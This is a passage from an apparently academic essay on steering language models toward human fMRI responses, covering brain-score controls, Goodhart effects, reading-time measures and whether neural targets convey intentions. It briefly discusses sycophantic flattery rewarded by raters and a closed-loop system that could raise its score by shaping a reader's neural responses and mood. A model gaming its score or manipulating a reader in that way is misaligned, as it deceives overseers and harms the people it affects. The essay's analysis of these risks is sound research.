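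This is a reasonable defence of the score as a way to compare finished models. Their developers were mostly trying to improve them at other tasks, so they put little pressure on the brain score. Steering that optimizes similarity directly, as in Xiao and colleagues' work, removes that protection. So does "brain-tuning", the kind of fine-tuning that Moussa and colleagues used and that The Transmitter's *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms* describes.

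The other parts of the reply don't carry over to steering either. Two measures that agree about finished models may disagree once someone optimizes one of them, as the results for regression and angular Procrustes illustrate. A score can also stop indicating how brain-like a model is long before it reaches the level of similarity between brains. Feather and colleagues' test allows a choice of measures, but a researcher steering a model has to pick at least one to optimize.

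### Controls for a steering experiment

A steering experiment therefore needs more controls than an ordinary brain score does. Nastase suggests testing the encoding model on more than held-out stories, for example by predicting responses to words that never appeared in the training data, or responses from other people. These tests would show whether the model has learned a relationship that holds outside one set of recordings.

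Researchers can also include the confounds (length, position, word rate and word frequency) in the regression alongside the activations. Feghhi and colleagues used banded ridge regression, which gives each group of features its own penalty, so a few confounds can still contribute to the prediction alongside 1,600 units. The relevant measure is how much the activations improve the prediction beyond the confounds alone. If steering raises the score but not this improvement, the gain probably comes from the confounds.

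As a further control, the researcher could predict each person's response from the simple features alone, then steer toward that prediction instead of the real recording. If the model's answers improved just as much, the rest of the recording would have contributed nothing to the improvement.

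## Brain scores compared with human-like behaviour

A gain in brain score that passed all these controls would still describe only a model's activations. People who want a more human-like model usually also want it to act more like a person, and its behaviour has to be measured separately.

Behavioural human-likeness is how closely a model's outputs or measures of its processing match human judgements, errors or reading times. Researchers can compare a model's ratings of, for example, how wrong an action is with people's ratings. They can check whether the model gets the same questions wrong as people do, or makes the same choices in an experiment. For reading, they can test whether people slow down on words to which the model assigns low probability.

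Accuracy and agreement with human answers are different quantities. Suppose a person answers 100 true-or-false questions and gets 20 wrong. A model that gets all 100 right agrees with the person on 80 of them. A model that gets the same 20 wrong agrees on all 100, despite being only 80% accurate. A third model, also 80% accurate but wrong on 20 other questions, agrees on just 60. If its errors were unrelated to the person's, the two would agree on about 68 (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68), so this model is less human-like than chance would predict. Reasoning gains from fMRI guidance, such as those Xiao and colleagues reported, are therefore not evidence of human-like behaviour.

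Some studies compare the brain scores and behaviour of existing models, which can reveal whether the two are correlated. Others train a model to raise or lower its brain score and observe what else changes. Only this second kind of study can show the effects of deliberately changing the score.

### Instruction tuning and reading times

The usual behavioural test for reading relies on surprisal, which is

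−log₂ p

where p is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. A word with a probability of 1/4 has a surprisal of 2 bits, and a word with a probability of 1/64 has a surprisal of 6. People tend to read surprising words more slowly, so researchers correlate surprisal with reading time, word by word, and use the correlation as a measure of human-likeness.

*Instruction-tuning Aligns LLMs to the Human Brain* (Aw, Montariol and colleagues, 2023) compared language models with human reading times as well as brain recordings. Instruction tuning trains a model on examples of requests paired with suitable responses. The study covered 8 models without this training and 17 instruction-tuned versions, which ranged from 77 million to 33 billion parameters. The brain scores came from three fMRI datasets of people reading or listening to sentences and stories, and the reading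 times came from 179 people who read ten stories.

Instruction tuning raised brain scores by 6.2% on average, with gains of 3.8% to 8.0% in the three datasets. It did not generally improve the fit to reading times, and for half of the models the fit stayed the same or got worse. Across models, the brain score correlated at 0.95 with the logarithm of model size and at 0.81 with accuracy on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects. The fit to reading times was not significantly related to model size or MMLU accuracy.

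The gain in brain score was small in absolute terms. LLaMA with 13 billion parameters scored 0.220, and its instruction-tuned version, Vicuna, scored 0.229. At 33 billion parameters, they scored 0.227 and 0.232. Part of the gain came from the extra training text rather than the instructions. When Aw and colleagues tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on the same examples with the instructions deleted, its brain score still rose, though by less.

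*Do Large Language Models Mirror Cognitive Language Processing?* (2024) also found that, across 23 models, similarity to fMRI responses correlated highly with ability, as measured by MMLU results and by scores on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. These votes measure which answers people prefer, and people often prefer answers they could not have written themselves.

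### Reading times over the course of training

Oh and Schuler found that surprisal from larger transformer models fits reading times worse than surprisal from smaller ones, even though the larger models predict text better. The amount of training data seems to be the main reason. For most models of current size, the fit is best after about two billion training tokens (words or pieces of words) and then declines. A plausible explanation is that a model trained on far more text than anyone could read can predict obscure surnames and technical terms that make most readers pause.

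AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *From Language to Cognition*, tracked brain scores and reading times together as models trained. They tested eight Pythia models, with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using 34 saved copies of each, from untrained to about 300 billion tokens. Their main analyses used 128 units from every model, so larger models had no advantage in the number of predictors. They chose units that responded more strongly to sentences than to a control condition. The results held with other numbers of units. They also held out entire stories or topics for testing.

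The brain score, averaged over five datasets, barely changed during the first 128 million training tokens. It then rose steeply, peaked at around 8 billion tokens, and levelled off or declined. More than 97% of the training came after the peak.

Scores on grammar tests also levelled off, at around 4 billion tokens, while scores on tests of world knowledge and reasoning kept improving. The brain score tracked grammar scores significantly more closely than knowledge and reasoning scores. AlKhamissi and colleagues conclude that the language network mainly encodes the form of language and that other brain systems may support its wider uses.

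This conflicts with the strong link between brain scores and world knowledge that Aw and colleagues found. Their models differed in size as well as in knowledge, and larger models usually have more units for an encoding model to combine. In the Pythia models, size did not reliably predict the brain score when the number of units was held constant. If the Pythia results hold more widely, a neural target taken from the language network may do little to improve a model that has already learned grammar.

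Up to about 2 billion training tokens, checkpoints with higher brain scores also matched human reading times better. After that the correlation faded, and in the larger models it became negative. The fading is only weak evidence that the two measures had diverged, because once the brain score levelled off, most of its remaining variation may have been noise, which would weaken any correlation. Noise is a less likely explanation for a negative correlation, but successive checkpoints of one model are not independent, so two slow, unrelated trends in opposite directions would also produce one.

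### Surprisal and activations as predictors

A brain score combines many activations, each with a fitted weight, while the reading-time test uses one number per word, its surprisal, and fits no weights. If the brain score rises but the fit to reading times does not, the reason could be either a difference between brain and behaviour or a difference between activations and surprisal.

In *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly*, Lin and Schuler (2026) used surprisal from 17 models in three families to predict brain responses in two fMRI datasets. The better a model was at predicting words, the worse its surprisal predicted the fMRI responses. Oh and Schuler found the same trend for reading times.

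*Vectors from Larger Language Models Predict Human Reading Time and fMRI Data* (Lin, Zhu and Schuler, 2025) used activations from 25 models to predict both reading times and brain responses. The largest model had 66 billion parameters and 9,216 units in its final layer. Larger models predicted the data significantly better in two of three reading-time datasets and one of two fMRI datasets, with no significant trend in the others.

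Lin and colleagues compared trained Pythia models with untrained ones of the same size to find out how much of this came from the number of units. Larger untrained models also predicted better than smaller ones in four of the five datasets. After they allowed for this, the contribution of training shrank as models grew, and on most datasets it reached zero at a few billion parameters. The table shows how the fit to human data changes as models get larger.

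| Predictor | Reading times | fMRI responses |
|---|---|---|
| Surprisal | Worse | Worse |
| Activations | Better in two of three datasets | Better in one of two datasets |
| Activations, relative to an untrained model of the same size | Worse | Worse |

The trend with model size depends much more on the predictor and the control than on whether the data are reading times or brain responses. It is therefore poor evidence that brain scores and human-like behaviour diverge. However, a researcher who used activations for one measure and surprisal for the other could reach opposite conclusions about the same models.

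Subtracting an untrained model's score is a strict control, because even an untrained model's activations carry information about the words and their order. A contribution of zero means training did not improve the prediction of neural responses, but the trained model could still represent language in a more human-like way that this kind of regression can't detect.

Instruction tuning does not change a model's number of units, so that number cannot explain the effect of tuning. But Aw and colleagues computed their brain score from activations and their behavioural measure, how well surprisal predicts reading times, from output probabilities. Instruction tuning is meant to change which words a model is likely to produce, so it could make surprisal a worse predictor of reading times even if the activations became more human-like. Predicting reading times from the activations before and after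 tuning would test this.

The choice of layer also affects how well surprisal fits human data. Kuribayashi and colleagues (2025), cited by Lin and colleagues, calculated surprisal at intermediate layers by applying the model's final output step to earlier activations. This surprisal fitted the data better than surprisal from the last layer. A model whose outputs match human readers poorly may therefore have made more human-like predictions at an earlier layer.

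### Removing what predicts the brain

In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, Merlin and Toneva (2026) lowered a model's brain score to see what else the model would lose. Random damage would also lower the score, so they had to remove whatever predicted brain responses while preserving the model's ability to predict text.

They trained each model on the text that people had read in a scanner, minimizing

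0.1 × L_text + 10 × L_brain

L_text is the usual error in predicting words. For L_brain, an added linear layer predicts the fMRI responses from the model's activations. L_brain is −r² averaged over voxels, where r is the correlation between predicted and actual responses. Squaring r matters because an inverted prediction with r = −0.5 is as informative as one with r = 0.5.

In gradient reversal, the added layer learns to predict the brain responses. The training signal then passes back into the language model with its sign reversed, which changes the model so that the responses become harder to predict. Over many steps, the model's activations lose information about the responses.

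For the control models, Merlin and Toneva used the same procedure but shuffled the order of the fMRI images. The shuffling left little brain-related information to remove, so these models kept their brain scores. This controls for the effects of extra training on the text and of the reversed gradient. They also trained "brain-tuned" models, without reversing the gradient, to raise the score.

They did this with BERT, the small version of GPT-2 and a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. The recordings came from eight people reading a Harry Potter chapter and six people reading stories from *The Moth Radio Hour*. They kept only cases where the brain score fell significantly and the ability to predict text did not change significantly. For BERT, six of the eight Harry Potter readers met both conditions.

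They then tested the models on more than 200 datasets from Holmes, a benchmark of linguistic competence. For each dataset, they trained a small classifier to detect a property, such as a word's part of speech, from the model's activations. A model won on a dataset if its classifier did significantly better than the other model's.

On average across the three language models and two sets of recordings, the control models won significantly more often than the models whose brain scores had been reduced. The effect was clearest for BERT. For GPT-2, it just missed significance on the Harry Potter recordings (p = 0.055) and was inconsistent on the Moth recordings, where the procedure had removed less of the brain score. The brain-tuned models beat the controls for every combination of model and recordings, particularly on syntax and semantics.

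This is the most direct evidence here that changing the brain score changes what a language model can do. Merlin and Toneva conclude that brain alignment is necessary for linguistic competence. That doesn't follow, because the procedure removes any information that predicts the recordings, including simple properties such as sentence length. Holmes tests for sentence length as part of syntax, so removing information about length would lower both the brain score and the Holmes score, even if nothing especially brain-like had been lost. A useful control would be to remove length, word frequency and position by gradient reversal, without brain data, and see how much of the loss in competence remains.

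The evidence that raising the score helps is less well controlled. The control models had both shuffled recordings and a reversed gradient, while the brain-tuned models had neither, so the recordings are not the only difference. The proper control would be a model tuned toward shuffled recordings without the reversal, as in Moussa and colleagues' experiment with speech models. Brain-tuned models did better than the original, untuned models in most combinations but worse in some, so part of their advantage over the controls may reflect damage to the controls.

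Even with perfect controls, these tasks would measure competence rather than human-likeness. One example in the benchmark is a choice between "does not" and "do not" in "A sketch of lights … appear". The correct answer is "does not", but people sometimes match the verb to the nearer noun and say "do not". A model that made this mistake as often as people do would be more human-like but would score lower.

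### Training on neural data from judgement tasks

*Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models* (Karpov, Cho and colleagues, 2024) came closer to testing human-like judgement. The researchers fine-tuned four models, with 108 to 864 million parameters, on fMRI recordings, on the everyday moral scenarios in the ETHICS benchmark, or on both. The recordings were of people reading about harmful, impure and neutral actions, some intentional and some accidental. Each participant rated how wrong each action was on a scale from 1 to 4.

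Adding the recordings did not reliably improve accuracy on ETHICS. RoBERTa-large averaged 80.6% with the recordings and 79.0% without them, while DeBERTa averaged 52.9% with them and 64.1% without. Accuracy varied too much between runs for either difference to mean much. Some DeBERTa runs barely beat guessing, and the best reached 92.3%.

Fine-tuning on the recordings did not meaningfully raise the brain score either. The score went from 0.271 to 0.273 for DeBERTa and from 0.173 to 0.156 for RoBERTa, with standard deviations of about 0.1. Scores were no better in regions associated with moral reasoning than in visual regions, which Karpov and colleagues included as a control. They suggest that larger datasets and better fine-tuning methods might be needed.

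The experiment can't reveal a Goodhart effect, because the score never rose. The accuracy measure was also unsuited to detecting one, since ETHICS marks each answer as right or wrong. The participants' own ratings would have been a better test. If people judged accidental harm less harshly than intentional harm, for example, a more human-like model should show a difference of about the same size.

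Dapello and colleagues (2022) found a more encouraging result in vision. They aligned image-recognition models with recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of macaques, a region involved in recognizing objects. This made the models' behaviour more like people's and made the models more robust to adversarial images, which are altered to cause mistakes. The training target came from monkeys, so the models cannot have improved by memorizing the responses of the people they were compared with.

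This shows that optimizing neural similarity can make behaviour more human-like, at least in vision. The result may not transfer to steering with fMRI, because electrodes in the cortex record from much smaller groups of neurons than a voxel contains, and recognizing an object is a simpler task than understanding a story.

### Separable measures and Goodhart effects

For a Goodhart effect on human-likeness to occur, someone must optimize the brain score, the score must rise, and its link to human-like behaviour must weaken. Researchers optimized the brain score in only some of the studies above.

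Aw and colleagues studied models trained to follow instructions, and AlKhamissi and colleagues studied models trained to predict the next word. Neither group optimized the brain score. Their studies suggest that the score and human-like reading can change separately. This makes a Goodhart effect possible, but it doesn't establish that optimizing the score would cause one.

The reading-time results resemble a Goodhart effect, but the measure being optimized is next-word prediction rather than a brain score. Early in training, the match to human reading times improves along with prediction. After about 2 billion tokens, the match gets worse while prediction continues to improve, so skill at prediction is no longer a reliable sign of human-like reading. Most developers were not trying to model human readers, so the worse match was not a failure for their purposes.

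Merlin and Toneva optimized the brain score. Linguistic competence improved relative to the controls when the score went up and worsened when it went down, so there was no Goodhart effect on competence at the optimization pressure they applied. They did not test whether the models became more human-like. Dapello and colleagues measured both neural similarity and behaviour in vision models, and the two improved together.

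None of these studies shows a Goodhart effect of the brain score on human-like behaviour. For language models, the effect remains a prediction, supported by evidence that brain scores and human-like behaviour can diverge but not by an experiment in which optimization caused the divergence.

Merlin and Toneva's models would be a good starting point for such an experiment. The models were trained for only five passes through the text, so a researcher could continue the brain-tuning for much longer, save copies along the way, and measure each copy's brain score on held-out recordings. They could then test how well each copy predicts reading times for other stories, using both surprisal and activations. GPT-2 and Llama would suit the surprisal test better than BERT, which fills in missing words using the text on both sides.

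The control would be the same tuning on shuffled recordings. If the match to reading times declined equally in the control and brain-tuned models, the cause would be prolonged training on a small amount of text. If it declined only in the brain-tuned models while their brain scores kept rising, that would be a Goodhart effect on behavioural human-likeness.

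## Whether matching a reader's neural response means sharing an intention

A model could reproduce human reading times and errors without sharing any particular person's intentions. Yet one of the main reasons to use brain data is to capture intentions, which people's behaviour can hide.

Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, make a detailed case for training models on neural recordings. Developers mostly train models on the products of human behaviour, such as written text and choices between answers. Mineault and colleagues argue that a model can imitate behaviour by a shortcut and then fail badly in situations unlike its training data. Neural recordings also reflect the process that led to the behaviour, so Mineault and colleagues compare training on them to process supervision, in which developers reward a model for each correct step as well as for the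 right answer.

They expect the recordings to help most where people find it hard to label or explain what they are doing, as in moral judgement, and where a mental state may not match behaviour, as with malice or sycophancy. For example, someone rating a model's answers might give full marks to a flattering answer while doubting it. The rating would reward the flattery, but a recording might contain a trace of the doubt.

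To conclude that a model steered toward a person's neural responses will share that person's intentions, one needs at least four premises:

1. The brain realizes a person's intentions.
2. Recordings contain information about those intentions.
3. A model whose activations predict the recordings contains that information too.
4. A model that contains the information will act on it.

Mineault and colleagues do not set out their case this way, and some of their proposals need only part of the argument. The least doubtful premise is that the brain realizes intentions. Few neuroscientists would dispute it, though a philosopher might add that what an intention is about also depends on the outside world. For example, a tenant who intends to write to "the landlord" means whoever owns the building, and a brain scan can't show who that is.

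### Intentions that researchers have decoded

Haynes, Sakai and colleagues (2007), in *Reading Hidden Intentions in the Human Brain*, scanned eight people as they made a series of private choices. On each trial, the word "select" appeared and the participant silently decided whether to add or subtract. Between 2.7 and 10.8 seconds later, two numbers appeared, followed by four possible answers in random positions. The participant pressed a button for the answer to the calculation they had chosen, which revealed their earlier decision. Because the positions were random, participants could not prepare a finger movement during the delay.

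A classifier identified the choice from activity during the delay with up to 71% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. That maximum comes from a search over many locations, so it may be somewhat inflated by luck. The best results came from the medial prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain near the midline. The overall level of activity there was the same for both choices, and only the pattern across voxels differed. Once participants began to calculate, the classifier no longer worked in that location but did work in one farther back.

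If the two choices are equally common and equally easy to recognize, 71% accuracy conveys about 0.13 bits per choice, whereas the button press conveys almost a full bit.

Such signals may reflect general preparation rather than a specific intention. NeuroVault's *Similar coding of freely chosen and externally cued intentions* describes an fMRI study that addressed this. The researchers could decode which task participants intended to do from activity in a network of frontal and parietal regions, both when participants chose the task themselves and when they followed a cue. The patterns were similar enough for a classifier to generalize between the two cases.

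Recordings can therefore contain information about an intention, at least when a person has a few known options. In Live Science's *Scientists Can Know Your Intentions*, Haynes warned that the research could not lead to a general mind-reading device, because researchers must observe people thinking particular kinds of thoughts before they can recognize the patterns. The intentions studied were also narrow. A participant who chose to add probably did not care about the sum, and any wider aim, such as finishing the session, was the same whichever calculation they chose.

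### Recordings of people following a story

The datasets behind most neural targets for language models are less suitable, because participants read or listened to stories and had little else to do. These recordings may still contain information about the characters' intentions, rather than the participants' own.

In *Decoding moral judgments from neural representations of intentions* (2013), Koster-Hale, Saxe and colleagues had people read short stories in which someone caused harm on purpose or by accident. In one story, the difference depended on whether the character knew about a cousin's peanut allergy. The researchers examined the right temporo-parietal junction, a region that responds when people think about what others believe or want. Across three experiments with 53 non-autistic adults, the region's activity patterns correlated at about 0.74 for stories of the same kind and 0.67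 for stories of different kinds (converted from the transformed values in the paper). People whose patterns differed more between the two kinds of story also distinguished more between intentional and accidental harm when they assigned blame (r = 0.6).

One experiment addressed the reader as "you", but no participant intended to harm a cousin. The recordings show that readers recognized an intention, not that they had it. Karpov and colleagues took their fMRI data from this line of research. If their fine-tuning had worked, the models might have become better at distinguishing deliberate from accidental harm, which is different from becoming less likely to cause harm.

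The neural pattern is also an unreliable guide to the moral judgement. In a fourth experiment, Koster-Hale and colleagues found no distinct patterns for intentional and accidental harm in 16 autistic adults. Autistic participants still assigned more blame for intentional harm, so they evidently used a distinction that this measure did not detect. The signal also varies with the subject matter. Chakroff, Dungan and colleagues (2015), in *When minds matter for moral judgment*, found information about intent in neural patterns for harmful acts such as assault but not for "impure" acts such as incest.

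The choice of brain region matters too. In *Differential Tracking of Linguistic vs. Mental State Content in Naturalistic Stimuli*, Paunov, Blank and colleagues (2022) compared the language network with the theory-of-mind network, the regions people use to reason about mental states. They scanned 43 people during stories, silent films and an explanatory text with almost no mental-state content, and measured how closely each person's activity in a network correlated with the other participants' average. On the explanatory text, this correlation was about 0.20 in the language network and 0.09 in the theory-of-mind network. On a silent animated film, it was about 0.44 in the theory-of-mind network. The language network generally followed silent films less closely than speech.

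Paunov and colleagues also cite earlier work showing that the language network does not respond to arithmetic, tests of executive function or social tasks without language. *The language network responds robustly to sentences across tasks* (Gao, Cheung and colleagues, 2026) reports that the network does respond strongly to sentences across different tasks. A neural target taken from this network would therefore mostly reflect what a text says. Haynes and colleagues decoded intentions from prefrontal regions, which such a target might leave out.

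The networks are not completely separate. The language network did follow silent films to some extent, perhaps because activity in one network influences the other. *Meaning as mentalization* describes EEG experiments in which reasoning about other minds affected the N400, a response usually linked to word meaning, and suggests that the two networks may coordinate very closely. This makes it more plausible that language recordings contain information about a character's or speaker's mental states, but it is weaker evidence that they reveal the reader's own plans. Paunov and colleagues could not have detected a private plan, because the correlations they measured retain only what a person's response has in common with other people's.

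### Reverse inference

Even if a recording contains information about an intention, a model could predict most of the recording for other reasons, and a researcher could mistake the match for a shared intention.

Inferring a mental state from brain activity is called reverse inference. The psychologist Russell Poldrack argued that many such inferences are invalid because the same brain region takes part in many mental processes. For example, *Data Triangulation in Consumer Neuroscience* notes that the anterior cingulate cortex responds to conflicting information but also to the gain and loss of rewards, so its activity alone doesn't show that someone is experiencing conflict.

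Bayes' theorem shows how much such activity can reveal. Suppose a quarter of the tasks in a set involve conflict, and the region is active in 80% of those and in 40% of the others. If the region is active, the probability of conflict is

(0.25 × 0.8) / (0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.4) = 0.40

The activity raises the probability from 25% to 40%, so conflict is still less likely than not. If the region were active in only 5% of the other tasks, the probability would be 84%. The strength of the inference depends on how selective the region is as well as how reliably it responds to conflict.

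*When fixing problems kills personal development* objects that some researchers have overreacted to Poldrack's critique by treating all reverse inference as invalid. The calculation supports this objection, since a selective response can be strong evidence. Patterns across many voxels can also distinguish mental states that produce the same overall activity, as they did for addition and subtraction. But selective responses are hard to find for the mental states that matter most to safety. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* quotes the view that many brain areas contribute to moral judgement but none is devoted specifically to it.

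Steering toward a recording can build a mistaken reverse inference into the model. Imagine two features of a model's activations, one that marks conflict in the text and one that marks rewards. An encoding model has learned that each raises a certain voxel's response by 1, so its weights are W = (1, 1). A reader then experiences conflict, and the voxel's response is 1 higher than predicted. With squared error as the measure of similarity, steering moves the activations in proportion to

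Wᵀ(y − Wx) = (1, 1)

The push strengthens the reward feature as much as the conflict feature, although the reader was not thinking about rewards. Adding a second voxel that responds only to conflict would resolve the ambiguity if the steering continued until the predictions for both voxels were correct. With real recordings, the researcher would need voxels that separate the intention from everything else that produces a similar response.

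A more basic difficulty arises when the intention varies but the text does not. In Haynes and colleagues' experiment, the only word on the screen was "select", whether the participant then chose to add or subtract. A language model given only that word would have the same activations on every trial, so an encoding model fitted to those activations would predict the same response for addition and subtraction. Any difference between the actual responses would count as noise. The encoding model could score well on the rest of the session without containing any information about the choice.

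Steering toward the recording from a single trial does not solve this, even though that recording differs with the choice. The encoding model has not learned which activations go with an intention to add, so it can only convert the difference into text features that happened to produce similar responses. For example, if the prospect of adding activated some of the same voxels as the word "more", the steering might make the language model more likely to mention larger quantities. To learn the intention itself, the encoding model would need an input that varies with it, such as a record of the participant's earlier choices.

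### Representing a goal and having one

Even if steering gave a model accurate information about someone's intention, the model might not pursue that intention. A police officer may work out a blackmailer's plan in order to stop it. Similarly, a language model needs information about a villain's goal to summarize a crime novel, but it does not pursue that goal by writing the summary.

A goal guides choices. Someone who intends to catch a train will take a taxi when the bus fails to arrive, and will stop looking for transport once on the train. Someone who merely knows about that intention need not do either. Evidence that a model has acquired a goal must therefore come from its choices in varied situations, including ones where the usual means fail. Decoding the goal from the model's activations would not be enough.

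Sadeghi and Becker similarly found that the best direction for detecting a property in a model's activations was usually not the best direction for changing the output. A model can therefore contain information in a form that a decoder can read but that has little influence on what the model writes.

Steering a model's activations toward fMRI responses can change its output, as Xiao and colleagues showed with "True" or "False" answers. But a different answer to one problem does not establish a lasting aim. Whether a model acts on information about an intention has to be tested separately for each kind of intention.

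### Three readers of a threatening letter

These problems can combine. Suppose three people each read this anonymous letter in a brain scanner: "Withdraw your complaint by Friday, or your employer will hear about your debts." The victim wants to keep their job, the letter's writer wants the complaint withdrawn, and a bystander who opened the envelope by mistake wants to know whether to call the police.

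The table shows which responses could agree. These are predictions and not experimental results.

| Response to | Whose could agree | What a matching model might learn |
|---|---|---|
| The printed words | All three | Word length and spelling |
| The meaning of the sentences | All three | What the letter demands and threatens |
| The writer's aim | Mainly the victim and bystander | That someone wants the complaint withdrawn |
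| Danger | The victim, and an author afraid of being caught | That the letter is alarming, but not for whom |
| What to do next | Probably none | Three different plans, if the recording contains them |

The evidence is mixed on whether fMRI could tell one person's aims from another's. *Overlapping Functional Representations of Self and Other Related Thought Are Separable Through MVPA* (2021) reports that thoughts about oneself and about other people activate some of the same regions, but that pattern analysis can separate them. *The dorsomedial prefrontal cortex computes task-invariant relative subjective value* cites evidence that the brain uses some of the same signals for what something is worth to oneself and to someone else. A target that combined whole regions into one number could miss the difference between the victim's loss and the author's gain.

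A high score would not show that a model shares a reader's intention. Suppose three readers want incompatible things, and 90% of the predictable variance in each reader's response is common to all three. The remaining 10% is specific to that reader and includes everything about their intentions. A model that reproduced only the common part would still correlate with each reader's predictable response at √0.9, or about 0.95. Averaging the three recordings to reduce noise would make the intentions even harder to recover, because the specific parts, if independent, would fall from 10% of the predictable variance to about 4%.

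A model steered to match one reader's full response might learn something more specific. It might write anxious or compliant replies after matching the victim, or describe the threat accurately and show no preference about the outcome after matching the bystander. The letter's author already knows what it says and may be rereading it to check that the threat is clear, so matching the author's response could make the model better at editing threats. It might not give the model the author's aim of having the complaint withdrawn, which is an aim the model should not have.

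Sharing an intention is therefore useful only if the intention is good. Mineault and colleagues recognize that people wage war, favour their own groups and fail to cooperate, so they propose copying selected human properties, such as robust perception and the capacity for cooperation. This is a sensible answer to the objection that human brains are poor models for safe AI, but it depends on knowing which part of a neural recording reflects cooperation. A researcher who gets that wrong could instead strengthen a skill such as predicting other people's behaviour, which helps the letter writer as much as anyone.

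### What recordings of goal-directed tasks would add

Mineault and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had yet clearly shown a safety benefit from fine-tuning on brain data. They mention a null result on moral decision-making, apparently from Karpov and colleagues, and suggest that the dataset may have been too small. Later work has done little to test the claim directly. Merlin and Toneva cite the idea that brain-aligned models may be safer, but they measured linguistic competence in models tuned on brain recordings of people reading stories. Xiao and colleagues used recordings of people solving problems, but all the participants had the same goal of answering correctly, so the recordings offer no contrast between intentions.

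The most useful proposal from Mineault and colleagues is to record people playing games that involve cooperation, deception or reasoning about other players, such as Diplomacy, poker and the cooperative card game Hanabi. They knew of no attempt to fine-tune a model on such recordings. In Diplomacy, a player might write "I will support your attack" and mean it in one round but not in another. The player's next move provides some evidence of whether the promise was sincere. Researchers could then test whether adding the recordings improves predictions of betrayal over those based only on the messages and the state of the game.

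They also suggest that a model could generate hidden "brain tokens", which represent a person's neural activity, and then base its text on them. This could help test whether a model acts on the information it contains. Researchers could replace the tokens from a sincere promise with those from a false one and leave everything else the same. If the model acts on that information, its next move should change.

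Behavioural data are a much cheaper alternative to neural recordings. Mineault and colleagues describe vision models that became more robust after training on people's judgements of image similarity, with no brain data. They cite estimates that speech conveys about 39 bits per second and that many other behaviours convey no more than 10. In their survey of brain–computer interfaces, decoding text from fMRI yielded about 7 bits per second, and decoding speech from implanted electrodes yielded up to 13. Intentions may be much harder to record at a useful rate. Haynes and colleagues' experiment yielded 0.13 bits per choice, which would be less than 0.05 bits per second even if every delay had lasted only 2.7 seconds. Newer methods might do better.

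Mineault and colleagues think neural data is most promising where behaviour cannot provide the information, or where recordings become cheap enough to compete with behavioural data. Hidden malice seems to be a case of the first kind, but a decoder for it would still need training examples in which researchers know whether malice is present. Haynes and colleagues labelled their examples using participants' honest button presses. Researchers could ask volunteers to deceive one another in a game, but would then have to assume that real malice produces a similar neural pattern.

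When an intention is rare, a decoder can also produce far more false alarms than correct detections. Suppose a decoder correctly classified 71% of malicious people and 71% of harmless people, and 100 people out of 10,000 were malicious. It would flag 71 malicious people and 2,871 harmless ones, so about 2.4% of those flagged would be malicious. A neural target based on such a decoder would mostly penalize harmless thoughts that produced a similar response.

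Neural recordings are noisy, so Mineault and colleagues recommend at least tens of hours per person, and ideally hundreds. A smaller first experiment could use the threatening letter. Each participant would read it several times in a scanner, as the victim, the author or the bystander, and then choose what to do next. Researchers could test whether a classifier can identify the role from the recordings alone. If it can, they could steer a model toward recordings from each role and give it the same choices, without telling it which role the reader had. As a control, they would steer toward recordings with the role labels shuffled. Suppose the model made the same choices as participants in the author role only when steered toward their recordings, and continued to do so when the letter and the available actions changed. That would be evidence that the recordings had conveyed something about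 the intention.

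## Model outputs that change the neural response they are matched to

Andric, Short and colleagues, and Xiao and colleagues all steered their models with stored recordings. In this open-loop arrangement, the target is fixed because the model's output cannot change responses that have already been recorded. A closed-loop system records a person while they read the model's output. If the score then rises, the model's activations may have moved toward the person's responses, or the text may have moved the person's responses toward what the encoding model predicts.

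If the tenant with the broken heating read successive drafts in such a system, drafts that focused on frozen pipes might raise the score by making the tenant's responses easier to predict. The effect on the tenant might last only while the text is on the screen, or it might persist as a change in mood or preferences.

### How a more reliable response raises the score

Even a brief effect is enough to raise the score. Part of any neural response is noise, and the reliability of a response is the share of its variance that would recur if the person read the same texts again. If the noise is unrelated to the model, then

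observed correlation = true match × √reliability

where the true match is the correlation the model would have with a noise-free response. With a true match of 0.6 and a reliability of 0.25, the observed correlation is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. If new texts raise the reliability to 0.64, it becomes 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, with no change in the model.

Vivid writing could raise reliability by holding the reader's attention. Formulaic writing that switches between alarm and reassurance could also raise it, by provoking strong reactions at the same points on every reading. Uniformly alarming text might not raise it, because the correlation depends on differences between passages rather than on the overall strength of the response.

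Re-estimating the noise ceiling on the new texts removes this gain. As a correlation, the ceiling is the square root of the reliability, so it rises from 0.5 to 0.8 and the normalized score stays at 0.6. A researcher who kept the old ceiling would report 0.48 / 0.5 = 0.96, a nearly perfect match.

The correction fails if the text amplifies only the part of the neural response that the encoding model already predicts. The table divides the variance of a hypothetical response into a part the encoding model predicts, a repeatable part it does not predict, and noise.

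| Text | Predicted | Missed | Noise | Raw score | Ceiling | Normalized score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.36 | 0.64 | 3 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Amplifies both repeatable parts | 1.92 | 3.41 | 3 | 0.48 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Amplifies only the predicted part | 4.69 | 0.64 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.94 |

In the last row, the normalized score rises from 0.60 to 0.94 although the model has not changed. This could happen if the encoding model mainly captured how surprising words are and the new texts varied mostly in that respect. The match to the reader's response would be real for those texts, so no correction for noise could remove it. But the encoding model would still predict the rest of the response, which might include whatever the reader wants, as poorly as before.

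The ceiling is also hard to estimate in a closed loop, because the system keeps producing new text and a person who rereads a passage already knows how it ends. If the response is weaker the second time, the estimated ceiling will be too low and the normalized score too high.

### Sentences that drive or suppress the language network

There is good evidence that text chosen with a language model can change neural responses in a predictable direction. Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues (2024), in *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models*, recorded fMRI responses from five people reading 1,000 varied six-word sentences. They fitted an encoding model that used GPT2-XL's activations to predict the average response of the left-hemisphere language network to each sentence. They then applied the encoding model to about 1.8 million sentences from existing text collections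 and selected the 250 with the highest predicted responses ("drive" sentences) and the 250 with the lowest ("suppress" sentences).

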